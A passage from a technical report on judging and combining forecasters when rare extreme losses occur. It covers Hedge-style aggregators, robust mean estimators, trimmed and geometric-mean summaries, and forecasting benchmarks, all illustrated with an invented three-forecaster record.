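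Coelho proves that part of this asymmetry is unavoidable for forecasts of expected shortfall, the average return on the worst days. When two such forecasts differ, the one that predicts milder losses can fall behind by an unlimited amount on a single day. Even if it is the better forecast, adding a tiny chance of a large enough loss would make it the worse one, and a record of ordinary length would almost certainly look the same. So a test that limits the chance of wrongly finding this forecast better to 5%, for every distribution with a finite mean, can't have more than a 5% chance of correctly finding it better either.

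To certify that the less conservative model is better, an evaluator has to assume something about how large losses can get, and the data contain little evidence about this. Certifying that it is worse requires no such assumption. Using Coelho's method on the full stock-index record, an evaluator could certify for 48% of model pairs that the less conservative model had done worse on the days when it predicted milder losses, but could never do so in 250-day windows.

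## What extreme losses do to aggregators that learn from past losses

An extreme loss can hurt a learning aggregator twice. It adds to the aggregator's total loss when it occurs, and it changes the weights used in every later forecast. How much the weights should change depends on whether the extreme loss helps predict future losses.

### Exponential weights on the invented record

The best-known learning rule is exponential weighting, or Hedge. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets it out in a few lines. Every expert starts with the same weight, and after each period the rule multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on its loss:

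$$w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}.$$

An expert's share in the next forecast is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The learning rate η determines how strongly the weights react to losses. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so with a constant η each expert's weight depends only on its total loss so far.

In the invented record, expert C loses 0.9 in an ordinary period and expert B loses 1.2, so with η = 0.1, C's weight relative to B's grows by 3%. In a crisis C loses 60 and B loses 25, and C's relative weight falls by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33. The crisis puts C 35 further behind B, and C makes up 0.3 per ordinary period, so its relative weight takes 35/0.3, or about 117, ordinary periods to recover. This recovery time doesn't depend on η, because a smaller η makes the fall shallower and the recovery slower in the same proportion.

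The table follows an aggregator that starts with equal weights and meets the crises in periods 20, 55 and 90. Its loss in each period is the weighted average of the experts' losses. (For squared and absolute error, the combined forecast does at least as well as this average.)

| Crisis | C's share before | C's share after | Aggregator's loss above B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 20 | 64% | 5% | 22.4 |
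| Period 55 | 13% | 0.4% | 4.5 |
| Period 90 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0.4 |

The aggregator's total regret against B is +23.1, and nearly all of it comes from the first crisis. The 19 quiet periods before that crisis had moved weight towards C, which loses more in a crisis. A fixed half-and-half split would have had a regret of +38, so learning helped, but only after the first crisis.

### Recurring crises, one-off shocks and data errors

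Cutting C's weight is right if crises recur. C has a lower expected loss than B only if crises come less often than about once in 118 periods, and the rule restores C's relative weight after about that many periods without a crisis. If the aggregator had ignored the crisis in period 20, C's share would have reached 83% by period 55, and the aggregator's loss in the second crisis would have exceeded B's by 29.1 instead of 4.5.

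If the crisis in period 20 is the only one, the aggregator's reaction to it is a mistake. C is the better expert in all 80 remaining periods but starts them with 5% of the weight. The aggregator's total loss is about 16 higher than if it had ignored the crisis.

A data error does the same harm but is easier to fix. If the learning rate is constant, the operator can correct C's total loss, and the weights immediately return to what they should have been. Only the extra losses suffered before the correction remain.

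An operator who can't tell which periods are errors could use a filter. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) proposes one for learning rules in general and measures its success by robust regret, which counts only non-outlier periods. *LEARN* (2024) also counts regret on clean periods only. When the 2021 filter is applied to a set of experts, the operator roughly sets k, the largest number of outliers to allow for, and the filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest losses so far. If the current loss is more than twice the smallest entry on the list, the aggregator skips that update. At most k entries can be outliers, so at least one is genuine, and the filter never lets through a loss more than twice the largest genuine one.

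Tolerating k outliers adds regret proportional to k times the largest loss that isn't an outlier. Van Erven and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, so the number of outliers has to grow more slowly than the number of periods for average regret to approach zero.

On the invented record, with each period measured by its largest expert loss, a filter with k = 1 skips the crisis in period 20 but not the one in period 55, because by then the list contains two losses of 60. With k = 3 it skips all three crises, C's share reaches 93% by period 90, and the aggregator's regret against B is about +60 instead of +23. Its robust regret, however, looks excellent at about −22. When choosing k, the operator has to decide whether the extreme losses are errors, which the filter should skip, or real crises, in which case skipping them does real damage.

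### Where the largest loss enters the guarantee

The standard guarantees for exponential weighting assume that losses are bounded. Write s_t for the gap between the highest and lowest expert loss in period t, S for the largest such gap in the record, and K for the number of experts. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, give the bound for a constant learning rate:

$$\text{total regret}\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,S^2\,T}{8}.$$

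The proof compares the aggregator's loss with an intermediate quantity, the mix loss:

$$m_t=-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)},$$

where p_t(i) is expert i's share. Over the whole record, the total mix loss exceeds the best expert's total by at most ln K/η, which is the price of starting with equal weights. In any one period, the aggregator's loss exceeds the mix loss by at most ηs_t²/8. The bound then replaces every s_t with S, as if every period were the worst one.

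For the invented record with η = 0.1, the regret is 23.1. Equal weights account for 6.9 of this, and the excess over the mix loss accounts for the other 16.2, of which 12.7 comes from the crisis in period 20. The bound allows 15.3 for each of the 100 periods, whether or not there is a crisis, so it comes to more than 1,500.

Choosing η to minimise the bound gives S√(T ln K / 2). If the gap never exceeded 0.3, as in ordinary periods, the aggregator's total regret would be at most 1.8. With S = 35, the bound is 206, or 2.06 per period, which is more than B's average loss. That choice of η also requires knowing S in advance.

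According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), a regret bound proportional to √(T log K) requires only bounded losses, and no algorithm can improve the rate. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the bound on average regret as 2h√(ln K / T) for payoffs between 0 and h. This bound goes to zero as T grows if h stays fixed. But when losses have a heavy tail with index κ, the largest loss grows roughly as T^(1/κ), so the average bound behaves like T^(1/κ − 1/2). It shrinks very slowly for κ = 3 and doesn't shrink at all for κ of 2 or less.

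AdaHedge is a version that needs no advance knowledge of the range. It sets η to ln K divided by the accumulated excess over the mix loss. Ballarin and colleagues quote its guarantee:

$$\text{total regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\ln K\sum_t s_t^2}\;+\;S\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\ln K+2\right).$$

Here the largest gap appears only once, in a second term that doesn't grow with T if losses are bounded. Theorists call such a term lower-order and usually ignore it, but on the invented record it is 102, while the main term is 50.

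The learning rate of AdaHedge can fall but never rise again, as *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) shows. By period 20 of the invented record, AdaHedge has η at about 3.6 and nearly all its weight on C. The crisis cuts η to 0.024, and from then on the weights hardly move. C still has a third of the weight after the crisis and 39% when the next one arrives. AdaHedge ends with a regret of about +46, twice that of plain exponential weighting with η = 0.1. (That comparison is a little unfair, since 0.1 happens to suit this record.)

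Extreme losses can do less harm when aggregators combine real forecasts. Ballarin and colleagues combined 1,000 neural-network forecasts of US GDP growth over 48 quarters, weighting them by squared errors with no upper limit. With their most varied set of the strongest type of network, AdaHedge's mean squared error was 52% below the historical mean's, compared with 17% for a simple average of the networks. Clipping the squared errors before computing the weights made relatively little difference to AdaHedge's accuracy.

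### A minor term that grows with the number of experts

Moulin and colleagues show how badly a lower-order term can behave when losses are unbounded. They assume only that the mean squared loss of every expert is at most some number θ. (This θ has nothing to do with the extremal index.) Their argument rests on a simple lemma. Take n independent variables, each equal to √n with probability 1/n and to 0 otherwise. The mean square of each is

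$$\frac{1}{n}\times(\sqrt n)^2=1,$$

however large n is. The chance that at least one of them is not zero is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 63% for large n. The expected maximum is therefore about 0.63√n. Each variable has a modest second moment, and yet the largest of them grows with the square root of their number.

A record with K experts and T periods contains KT losses. Moulin and colleagues build each loss from an ordinary part between 0 and 1 plus a spike with a random sign, using the lemma's spike with n = KT. Each loss has a mean square below 4, but the expected largest loss is about 0.63√(KT). The table compares this expected largest loss with the main term √(θT ln K) for θ = 4 and T = 1,000, leaving out the constants in the bounds.

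| Experts | Main term | Expected largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 63 |
| 100 | 136 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 166 | 632 |

Both columns grow as √T, so a longer record doesn't change their ratio. The largest loss, supposedly a minor term, exceeds the main term once there are more than about 36 experts.

Moulin and colleagues sketch an argument that extreme losses can increase the actual regret of most existing methods, not just loosen the bounds on it. These methods keep the learning rate η below 1 divided by the largest loss, because their proofs require this for stability. If the best expert is ahead by 1 per period, exponential weighting takes on the order of (ln K)/η periods to concentrate on it, and loses up to 1 in each of them. A larger maximum loss forces η to be smaller, which increases the regret.

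The lemma describes a worst case, though, because the size of the spike depends on the length of the record. For a fixed distribution with κ above 2, the expected largest loss grows only as (KT)^(1/κ). Moulin and colleagues work this out for the Fréchet distribution, a standard heavy-tailed one. With κ = 3, 1,000 periods and 100 experts, their formulas give an expected largest loss of 63 and a main term of 111. With 1,000 experts, the two are about equal.

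The spikes in the lemma also occur independently across experts. Experts who forecast the same quantity mostly have their extreme losses together, so the largest loss depends much more on T than on K. This term matters less for an aggregator of ten weather models than for one that combines a thousand unrelated trading strategies.

### Skipping some updates

The remedy of Moulin and colleagues is to leave the most extreme values out of the learning rule, separately for each expert. They give two algorithms. The simpler one adjusts the previous period's weights in the following steps:

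1. Compute the aggregator's regret against each expert in this period.
2. Add the square of that regret to a running total for the expert. Add the weighted average of all the squares to a shared total. The square root of the larger total is the expert's scale.
3. Set the expert's learning rate to √ln(KT) divided by its scale.
4. If the regret is larger in size than one divided by the learning rate, treat it as zero for this expert. Otherwise use it to update the weight.

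The algorithm also keeps every expert's share at or above 1/(KT), so that none disappears for good.

Skipping adds little regret in the long run. If a regret r is larger in size than 1/η, then |r| is less than ηr², a term the proof already has to sum. These terms add up to roughly the square root of the sum of squared regrets, so the bound has no separate term for the largest loss.

This algorithm guarantees an expected regret of order √(θT log(KT)). If losses follow one fixed distribution and the best expert's expected loss is lower than the runner-up's by Δ, the guarantee improves to θ log(KT)/Δ, which hardly grows with T. The other algorithm recomputes the weights from all the retained values and shrinks a value whenever it raises the scale. Its regret guarantee is of order √(θT log K), but it lacks the improved guarantee for a clear best expert. Neither algorithm requires θ or the range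 of the losses as input.

Step 4 in effect skips a regret if its square is more than 1/ln(KT) of the larger running total. With two experts and 100 periods, that share is 19%. If all crises produce the same regret, the rule skips the first five and starts to learn at the sixth. The invented record has only three crises. By period 20 the algorithm has 99.5% of its weight on C, and the crises barely change that. Its regret against B ends at about +77, as bad as following C throughout. In a record of 1,000 periods with about 30 crises, it would skip the first seven and learn from the rest.

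Moulin and colleagues also analyse squared error, which matters more to most forecasters. Suppose the forecasts always lie between −Y and Y, and the mean square of the outcomes is at most σ. The classical regret bound is 2 ln K times the expected largest squared error. If outcomes can spike to √T with probability 1/T, that expectation grows in proportion to T, so the bound doesn't show that average regret shrinks over time. A variant of the skipping algorithm guarantees an expected regret of order (Y² + σ) log(KT). It requires only that the outcomes have finite variance, because the difference between two squared errors is linear in the outcome. Realised volatility has a tail index near 3/2, so it doesn't meet that condition.

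### Losses with infinite variance

Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, replace the finite second moment with a weaker condition. The mean of |loss|^(1+ε) must be at most θ, for some ε between 0 and 1. A tail index κ between 1 and 2 satisfies this for any ε below κ − 1. They prove that the best expected regret any algorithm can guarantee is, up to constants,

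$$(\theta T)^{\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}}\,(\log K)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}}.$$

When ε = 1, this is the familiar √(θT log K). When ε = 0.5, total regret grows as T^(2/3) and average regret shrinks as T^(−1/3), the same rate as the error of an ordinary average when κ = 1.5.

The proof that no algorithm can do better uses an example much like the invented record. One expert never has a loss, while the others occasionally have a very large one. With θ = 1 and ε = 0.5, for instance, the bad experts could lose 100 once in 1,000 periods, an average of 0.1 per period. A single loss identifies a bad expert, but a period without one provides almost no evidence about whether an expert is good. After 100 periods, about 90% of the bad experts still have no losses. With 100 experts, it takes about 4,600 periods for the average number of bad experts without a loss to fall to one.

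The algorithms of Moulin and colleagues don't reach this rate when ε is below 1, because a spike that they leave out of the update still enters the scale. Shibukawa and Ito construct a case with two halves. In the first half, all losses are zero, except that about once two randomly chosen experts receive a huge loss and an equally huge gain. In the second half, one expert is steadily better than the rest. The algorithms discard the spike, but its square goes into the shared total, which raises the scale of every expert and makes learning in the second half very slow.

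With 512 experts, 10,000 periods, θ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the spike is about 11,800. In the √(θT log K) algorithm, it leaves the other 510 experts with a learning rate of 0.003. Over long enough records, regret is then too high by a factor of about K^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))), which is 2.8 here. The factor falls to 1 at ε = 1, where the original guarantee applies.

If ε were known, the repair would be to accumulate regrets raised to the power 1 + ε instead of their squares. Shibukawa and Ito avoid having to know it by adding the following amount to the scale, where x is the regret and s is the scale so far:

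$$\phi_s(x)=\min\!\left(\frac{x^2}{s},\,|x|\right).$$

A regret x adds x²/s if it is smaller than the scale s, so small values count for little, and only its own size |x| if it is larger. Both amounts are at most |x|^(1+ε)/s^ε for every ε between 0 and 1, so the same rule works whatever the true ε is. For the spike of 11,800, this rule gives the unaffected experts a learning rate of about 0.16, roughly 50 times as high as before.

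The main algorithm achieves the best possible rate without being given ε, θ or the length of the record. A second algorithm matches that rate up to logarithmic factors and does better when one expert is clearly best.

Shibukawa and Ito add a simpler rule for losses that follow a fixed distribution. It divides the record into blocks, averages each expert's losses within each block, and follows the expert with the lowest median block average. After the invented record's 100 periods, it would use nine blocks of 11 periods. Only three of them contain a crisis, so crisis losses don't affect the medians and the rule follows C. At a crisis rate of 3%, the record must reach about 210 periods before a typical block contains a crisis.

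### Simulated comparisons

Both papers test their algorithms only on artificial losses. Moulin and colleagues used K experts, with K between 15 and 135, over T = 20K periods. The best expert had an average loss of 0, and the others had an average loss of 1. In each period, every expert had a 1 in T chance of a spike of size √(KT) in either direction, so each had one spike on average over the T periods. With 135 experts and 2,700 periods, the spikes were about 600.

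AdaHedge and two other established methods had considerably higher regret than the new algorithms, although those two received the largest loss in advance. When the spikes were only of size 2, most methods did about equally well, but Squint, one of the established methods, did much worse. The test with large spikes is harsher than the theory's constant-θ case because their mean square is K, which grows with the number of experts.

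Shibukawa and Ito ran 100 simulations for each setting, with 10,000 periods and 16 to 512 experts. In their two-halves example with ε = 0.5, the regret of the older skipping algorithms rose with the number of experts. The new algorithms had lower regret and no comparable rise. With ε = 1, the older algorithms' regret still rose, but less.

In a steadier design, one expert was better by 1 throughout and, with ε = 0.5, each expert had a 1 in 10,000 chance per period of a spike of about 464. The main new algorithm beat the older ones except with 16 experts. The second algorithm did so only when it knew the length of the record in advance. With ε = 1, the new and old methods responded similarly to the number of experts. The new methods' advantage is therefore clearest with many experts and infinite variance, and an operator with a dozen experts may see no advantage.

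### Expected regret and the regret of one record

All these rates apply to expected regret and don't limit the regret on any single record. In the lemma's example with 100 experts and 1,000 periods, a spike that hits an expert with all the weight changes the aggregator's total loss by about 316, while the main term of the expected-regret guarantee is 136.

Moulin and colleagues prove a bound that holds on every record, but it contains the record's own squared regrets, so a spike raises the bound along with the regret. For the skipping algorithm on the invented record, the explicit version of the bound is about 1,600, more than eight times B's total loss.

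Clipping losses inside the learning rule also doesn't change the aggregator's score. In each crisis of the invented record, the skipping algorithm loses almost 60. It ignores that loss when it updates B's weight, but anyone who relied on the forecast still bears it, so it belongs in the average regret. Over the 97 ordinary periods, the same aggregator beats B by about 28. An operator who clips the three crises for learning would need a separate reason to trim them when scoring the record.

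## Medians, trimmed means and other robust summaries

A robust summary is a number that a few extreme values cannot move very far. Some evaluators use one to estimate expected regret with less risk of a large error, and that estimate should still reflect the crises. Others use one to describe performance in a typical period, for which the crises hardly matter. A summary that suits typical performance can give the wrong sign for expected regret. In the invented record, A's regret against B is −0.2 in each of the 97 ordinary periods and +15 in each of the three crises, so the median is −0.2 but the mean is +0.256.

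### Removing or capping the extremes

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. A's median regret against B is −0.2, so A is the better forecaster by this measure. The median would be the same if each crisis cost 15 million, and it would not change until half of all periods were crises.

A trimmed mean lies between the mean and the median. The evaluator sorts the n values, removes the g smallest and the g largest, and averages the rest:

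$$\bar x_g=\frac{1}{n-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{n-g}x_{(i)},$$

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Trimming 1% from each end of the invented record removes one crisis and one ordinary period, and A's average regret against B falls to +0.110. Trimming 2% gives −0.042, and trimming 5% gives −0.2. The sign therefore depends on the trimming share, and there is no reason in the record itself to prefer 2% to 1%.

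The choice matters even more with three forecasters. The table trims each forecaster's own losses before averaging them.

| Share trimmed from each end | A | B | C | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 1.91 | 2.67 | B |
| 1% | 1.80 | 1.69 | 2.11 | B |
| 2% | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.52 | A |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 | C |

An evaluator who picked the share after seeing the results could make any of the three forecasters win. (Here it makes no difference whether the evaluator trims losses or loss differentials, because all three forecasters have their worst losses in the same periods. If their worst losses fell in different periods, trimming each forecaster's losses separately would mean judging them on different days.)

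A Winsorised mean keeps every period but pulls the extremes in. The evaluator replaces the g smallest values with the next smallest, and the g largest with the next largest:

$$\bar x_g^{W}=\frac{1}{n}\left[g\,x_{(g+1)}+\sum_{i=g+1}^{n-g}x_{(i)}+g\,x_{(n-g)}\right].$$

With Winsorising at 1% or 2%, A's regret against B is still +0.256, because the next largest value comes from another crisis of the same size. At 3% it drops to −0.2, and it is the same at 5%. Winsorising substantially reduces an extreme value only if the values just below it are much smaller, so it works well for a single data error but badly for a group of similar crises.

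### Counting wins and averaging ratios

A win rate is the share of periods in which one forecaster has a lower loss than another, usually with ties counted as half a win. A beats B in 97% of periods, and C beats both A and B in 97% of periods. Win rates therefore rank C first, A second and B last, which is the reverse of their ranking by average loss.

Win rates can also fail to rank forecasters. Suppose forecasters A, B and C have losses of (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) over three periods. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two of the three periods. The medians of the pairwise loss differentials form the same cycle. Comparisons of average loss cannot form a cycle, and in this example all three averages equal 2.

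For losses that are always positive, an evaluator can divide one forecaster's loss by the other's in each period and take the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$G=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\ell_t(A)}{\ell_t(B)}\right).$$

The ratio of A's loss to B's is 0.83 in an ordinary period and 1.6 in a crisis. The geometric mean of the ratios across all periods is 0.85, which favors A by 15%, but A's mean loss is 13% higher than B's. The two measures disagree because one crisis offsets 75 ordinary periods in actual losses but fewer than three on the logarithmic scale that the geometric mean uses.

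Halving and doubling a loss cancel out in a geometric mean. If the ratios of two forecasters' losses are ½ and 2, their geometric mean is 1. Their ordinary mean is 1.25 whichever forecaster is in the denominator, so each would appear 25% worse than the other.

All these summaries favour B if crises are frequent enough, but their thresholds differ widely. A has a higher expected loss than B once crises exceed 1.3% of periods. A 5% trimmed mean favours B only when crises exceed about 6.2%, the geometric mean above 28%, and the median and win rate above 50%. Over most of the range between 1.3% and 50%, a longer record only makes the median more certain to favour A, because A does have the lower loss in a typical period.

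### Better estimates of the mean

Statisticians have also developed robust estimators of the mean itself. In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010), Olivier Catoni explains that these are useful because the ordinary average has a weakness in its chance of a very large error, even though no estimator has a lower worst-case mean squared error over a class of distributions that includes the normal ones.

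Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, a survey of these estimators, compare them by the error that they exceed with probability at most δ. If all one knows is that the values are independent with standard deviation σ, the guarantee for the ordinary average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}},\qquad\text{whereas the best estimators achieve the order of}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

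The two expressions differ modestly at ordinary values of δ, but the gap becomes large as δ shrinks. They are 4.5 and 1.7 times σ/√n at δ = 5%, and 32 and 2.6 times σ/√n at δ = 0.1%.

The median of means, which Shibukawa and Ito use in their block rule, reaches this order. It splits the data into k equal blocks of m periods, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. Each average has at least a 75% chance of lying within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the block averages do, which has probability at most e^(−k/8).

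On the invented record, the median of the block means depends on the number of blocks, k. With ten blocks, three contain one crisis each and the other seven each average −0.2, so the median is −0.2. With five blocks of 20 periods, three contain one crisis each and each of those averages +0.56, so the median is +0.56. With three blocks, each contains one crisis and the median is +0.26.

Blocks must be long enough for a typical one to contain a crisis, which takes at least 23 periods at a 3% crisis rate. To keep the bias from skewness small, Lugosi and Mendelson's rule limits the number of blocks, k, to at most 2σ³√n/ρ, where ρ is the average cubed distance from the mean. For the invented record this allows three blocks, too few for the accompanying theorem to guarantee anything. Even without this bias, the method's standard error is about 25% larger than that of the ordinary average in long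 records with moderate tails.

Catoni's estimator keeps all the values but reduces the influence of distant ones. The ordinary average is the number y for which the deviations Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the number y for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\big(\alpha(X_i-y)\big)=0,\qquad \psi(x)=\ln\!\left(1+x+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\right)\text{ for }x\ge 0,$$

with ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary deviations count in full. For large x it grows only like a logarithm. The constant α determines where the slowdown begins, and the best choice depends on n, σ and δ.

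For the invented record, σ is about 2.6. With α set for a 5% risk, Catoni's estimate of A's regret against B is +0.19. Each crisis lies 14.8 above this estimate, but the estimator treats it as 12.7 above. Unlike the median of ten block means, Catoni's estimate is close to the average and has the same sign.

However, the result depends on knowing σ, and most of σ comes from the crises. Someone who estimated σ at 0.4, perhaps after a calm year, would get about −0.01 from the same 100 periods. Lugosi and Mendelson call it unrealistic to know the variance in advance, but an upper bound on it is enough, and there are methods for choosing α from the data.

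A trimmed mean can also estimate the mean if the trimming share shrinks as the record grows. Lugosi and Mendelson credit Oliveira and Orenstein with proving that a share proportional to log(1/δ)/n works for every distribution with finite variance. The number of trimmed values then doesn't depend on the length of the record. If an evaluator always removed the 27 largest and 27 smallest values, A's average regret against B would be +0.22 in a record of 10,000 periods with 300 crises. A fixed share of 5% would still give −0.2.

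The survey analyses a variant that splits the record in two, uses one half to set upper and lower limits, and averages the other half after moving any value beyond a limit to that limit. This is closer to Winsorising than to trimming. For a 5% risk and 100 periods, the survey's formula puts the limits 54% of the way in from each end of the sorted values, so they would cross. The method is meant for much longer records.

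### Why none of them settles the sign

For each estimator, the table gives an error bound that holds with at least 95% probability, assuming independent periods and σ = 2.6. The last column gives the record length at which this bound falls to 0.256, the size of A's average regret.

| | Error with 100 periods | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.16 | about 2,050 |
| Median of means | 2.5 | about 9,800 |
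| Catoni's estimator | 0.73 | about 760 |
| Lower limit for any estimator | 0.45 | about 310 |

The last row is σ√(log(1/δ)/n). Lugosi and Mendelson state that for any estimator there is a distribution with this σ on which its error exceeds 0.45 at least 5% of the time. If the error can be 0.45, an estimate of +0.256 could reflect an expected regret from about −0.2 to +0.7, so even an ideal estimator couldn't guarantee the right sign from 100 periods.

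An example of the kind used in the proof shows why. One forecaster's regret is zero except for a 1.8% chance per period of +19, and another's is zero except for the same chance of −19. Their expected regrets are about +0.36 and −0.36, and σ is 2.6 for both. About 16% of 100-period records contain no extreme period, and those records are identical for the two forecasters. On those records, any estimator must give the same answer for both, which is wrong for at least one of them.

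The median of means has the worst guarantee in the table, even though theorists recommend it for heavy tails. Its guarantee beats the ordinary average's only when the accepted risk is below about 0.6%. These are worst-case guarantees with loose constants, so actual errors are usually smaller. Still, the comparison shows that robust estimation of a mean is much more useful to someone who makes thousands of estimates and must avoid even one terrible error than to someone who has a single record and accepts a 5% risk.

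If the variance is infinite, there is no finite σ and the guarantees in the table do not apply. The median of means still works if the mean of |X − μ|^(1+α) is finite for some α between 0 and 1. Here μ is the true mean, and α is unrelated to Catoni's constant. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) adapts Catoni's estimator to the same condition. For α = 0.5, 100 periods and a 5% risk, Lugosi and Mendelson's bounds put the best guaranteed error between 0.33 and 5.7 times the natural scale of the deviations, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a record like this.

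All these methods require the user to choose δ in advance because, as Lugosi and Mendelson show, no single estimator is near-optimal at every risk level unless one assumes more than finite variance. They also require the periods to be independent. If the three crises fell in consecutive periods within one block, the median of five block means would be −0.2 instead of +0.56.

### Forecasting practice since the M-competition

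Forecasters adopted medians and trimming because rankings based on squared errors kept changing. In the M-competition of 1982, a contest on 1,001 economic and demographic series, a Bayesian method had the lowest root mean squared error, and one commentator declared it the most accurate. The statistician Chris Chatfield later showed that just five of the series dominated that ranking.

Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, tested six ways of summarising errors on 191 of these series. They ranked 11 to 13 forecasting methods on five separate subsamples and measured how well the rankings agreed. Three of the summaries use the relative absolute error, a method's absolute error divided by that of a random walk, which forecasts that the next value will equal the last known one. This ratio can become very large when the random walk is almost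 right, so Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios above 10 with 10. They also replaced ratios below 0.01 with 0.01.

| Summary | Average rank correlation between subsamples |
|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.20 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.53 |
| Median relative error | 0.58 |
| Share of series on which the method beat the random walk | 0.70 |

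For one-year-ahead forecasts, the win share had as much statistical power with 18 series as the root mean squared error had with 170. Using a median did not always help, and Armstrong and Collopy were surprised to find that the median percentage error was less reliable than the mean percentage error.

A summary can rank forecasters consistently across subsamples and still rank them wrongly. In the invented process, A's win rate against B would be close to 97% in almost every sample, even though A has the higher expected loss. Armstrong and Collopy also compared each summary with a consensus ranking. The win share did poorly, with an average correlation of 0.69, and the root mean squared error did worst, at 0.62. But the consensus was an average over the same six summaries, only one of which squares the errors, so part of the root mean squared error's poor result comes from how the consensus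 was constructed.

They advised choosing between methods by the median relative error when few series are available and by the median percentage error otherwise. For tuning a model they preferred the geometric mean, because medians barely respond to small improvements. They acknowledged that their study ignores large errors, which can be the main concern in forecasts of floods, power shortages or the cash flow of a weak company. In those cases they thought the root mean squared error might be appropriate.

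Their limits of 0.01 and 10 are also lopsided for a geometric mean. On a logarithmic scale, 0.01 is twice as far from 1 as 10 is, so one very lucky forecast at the lower limit cancels two disastrous forecasts at the upper limit.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed scaled errors as a way to avoid tiny denominators. The mean absolute scaled error divides a method's average error by the average error that a simple forecast made on past data:

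$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

Here T is the number of past observations, H the number of forecasts and m the length of a season, such as 12 for monthly data. Because the denominator averages over many periods, it no longer matters if the simple forecast happens to be almost exact in one of them. The numerator is still an ordinary average, so a crisis during the forecast period affects it as much as before. Hyndman and Koehler also object to ranking methods against one another, as the M-competition did, because the ranks depend on how many methods take part and don't show how large the errors are.

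### Clipped ratios in current benchmarks

Current benchmarks mostly combine scaled errors with a geometric mean. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, compare forecasting models on 100 tasks, each consisting of a dataset and a forecast horizon. They divide a model's error E on task r by that of a seasonal naive baseline, which repeats the value from one season earlier. They then clip the ratio to between 0.01 and 100 and turn the geometric mean into a skill score:

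$$S=1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{r=1}^{100}\ln\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{base}}};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right).$$

These limits are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. If no ratio reaches them, the choice of baseline cannot affect the ranking, because the baseline's errors cancel in the ratio of two models' geometric means.

The logarithm reduces the influence of extreme tasks more than clipping does. Among 100 tasks, one on which a model is 10,000 times worse than the baseline would multiply the model's geometric mean by 1.10 without clipping and by 1.05 with it, but would add 100 to an ordinary mean of the ratios. The lower clipping limit matters more than the upper one, because without it a single error of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero.

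The clipping and the logarithm apply only between tasks. Within a task, the score is an ordinary average over series and time steps, so extreme errors have their full effect. If the invented record were one task, A's ratio to B would be 1.13 and B would win. If each of the 100 periods were a separate task, the geometric mean would be 0.85 and A would win. The division into tasks therefore affects how much a crisis counts.

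A model that crashes on a task receives the baseline's score, so its ratio on that task is 1. This is better than the ratio it would get from any forecast worse than the baseline.

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of skill score on 37,665 simulated tasks, with a baseline that repeats the last value. In about half the tasks, the model forecasts the effect of an event it has already seen, and in the rest the inputs go beyond their past range. Linear regression has a skill of 26% overall, but this combines 49% on familiar events with −7% on new ones, where it does worse than repeating the last value. The overall score would mislead anyone who uses such a model to plan for unprecedented conditions.

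EnergyBench, the live electricity benchmark, lets visitors to its website combine the results for different series by the mean, the median or the geometric mean. Genov and colleagues use the geometric mean in their own tables, and that choice decides the ranking of two simple forecasts. Their climatology forecast predicts each quarter-hour from past values at the same time of day and year, and their baseline repeats the value from a week earlier. The ratio of climatology's error to the baseline's is 1.17 for prices, 0.63 for wind, 0.87 for solar and 1.84 for load. The geometric mean over all 22 series is 0.988, so climatology narrowly beats the baseline. The ordinary mean would be at least 1.06, which would put the baseline ahead. Compared with the ordinary mean, the geometric mean gives more weight to climatology's low ratio for wind and less to its high ratio for load.

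### Win rates in current benchmarks

Fev-bench also reports an average win rate, the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Rankings by win rate and skill score mostly agree, with Chronos-2 first on both, but they differ further down. For probability forecasts, an ensemble of statistical models has a higher win rate than CatBoost, a method based on decision trees (45.5% against 34.4%), but a lower skill score (20.7% against 23.0%). The ensemble crashed on four tasks, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because its skill score would still have been only about 21.5% if it had done as well on those four as on the other 96. TabPFN-TS is sixth by win rate and fourth by skill score.

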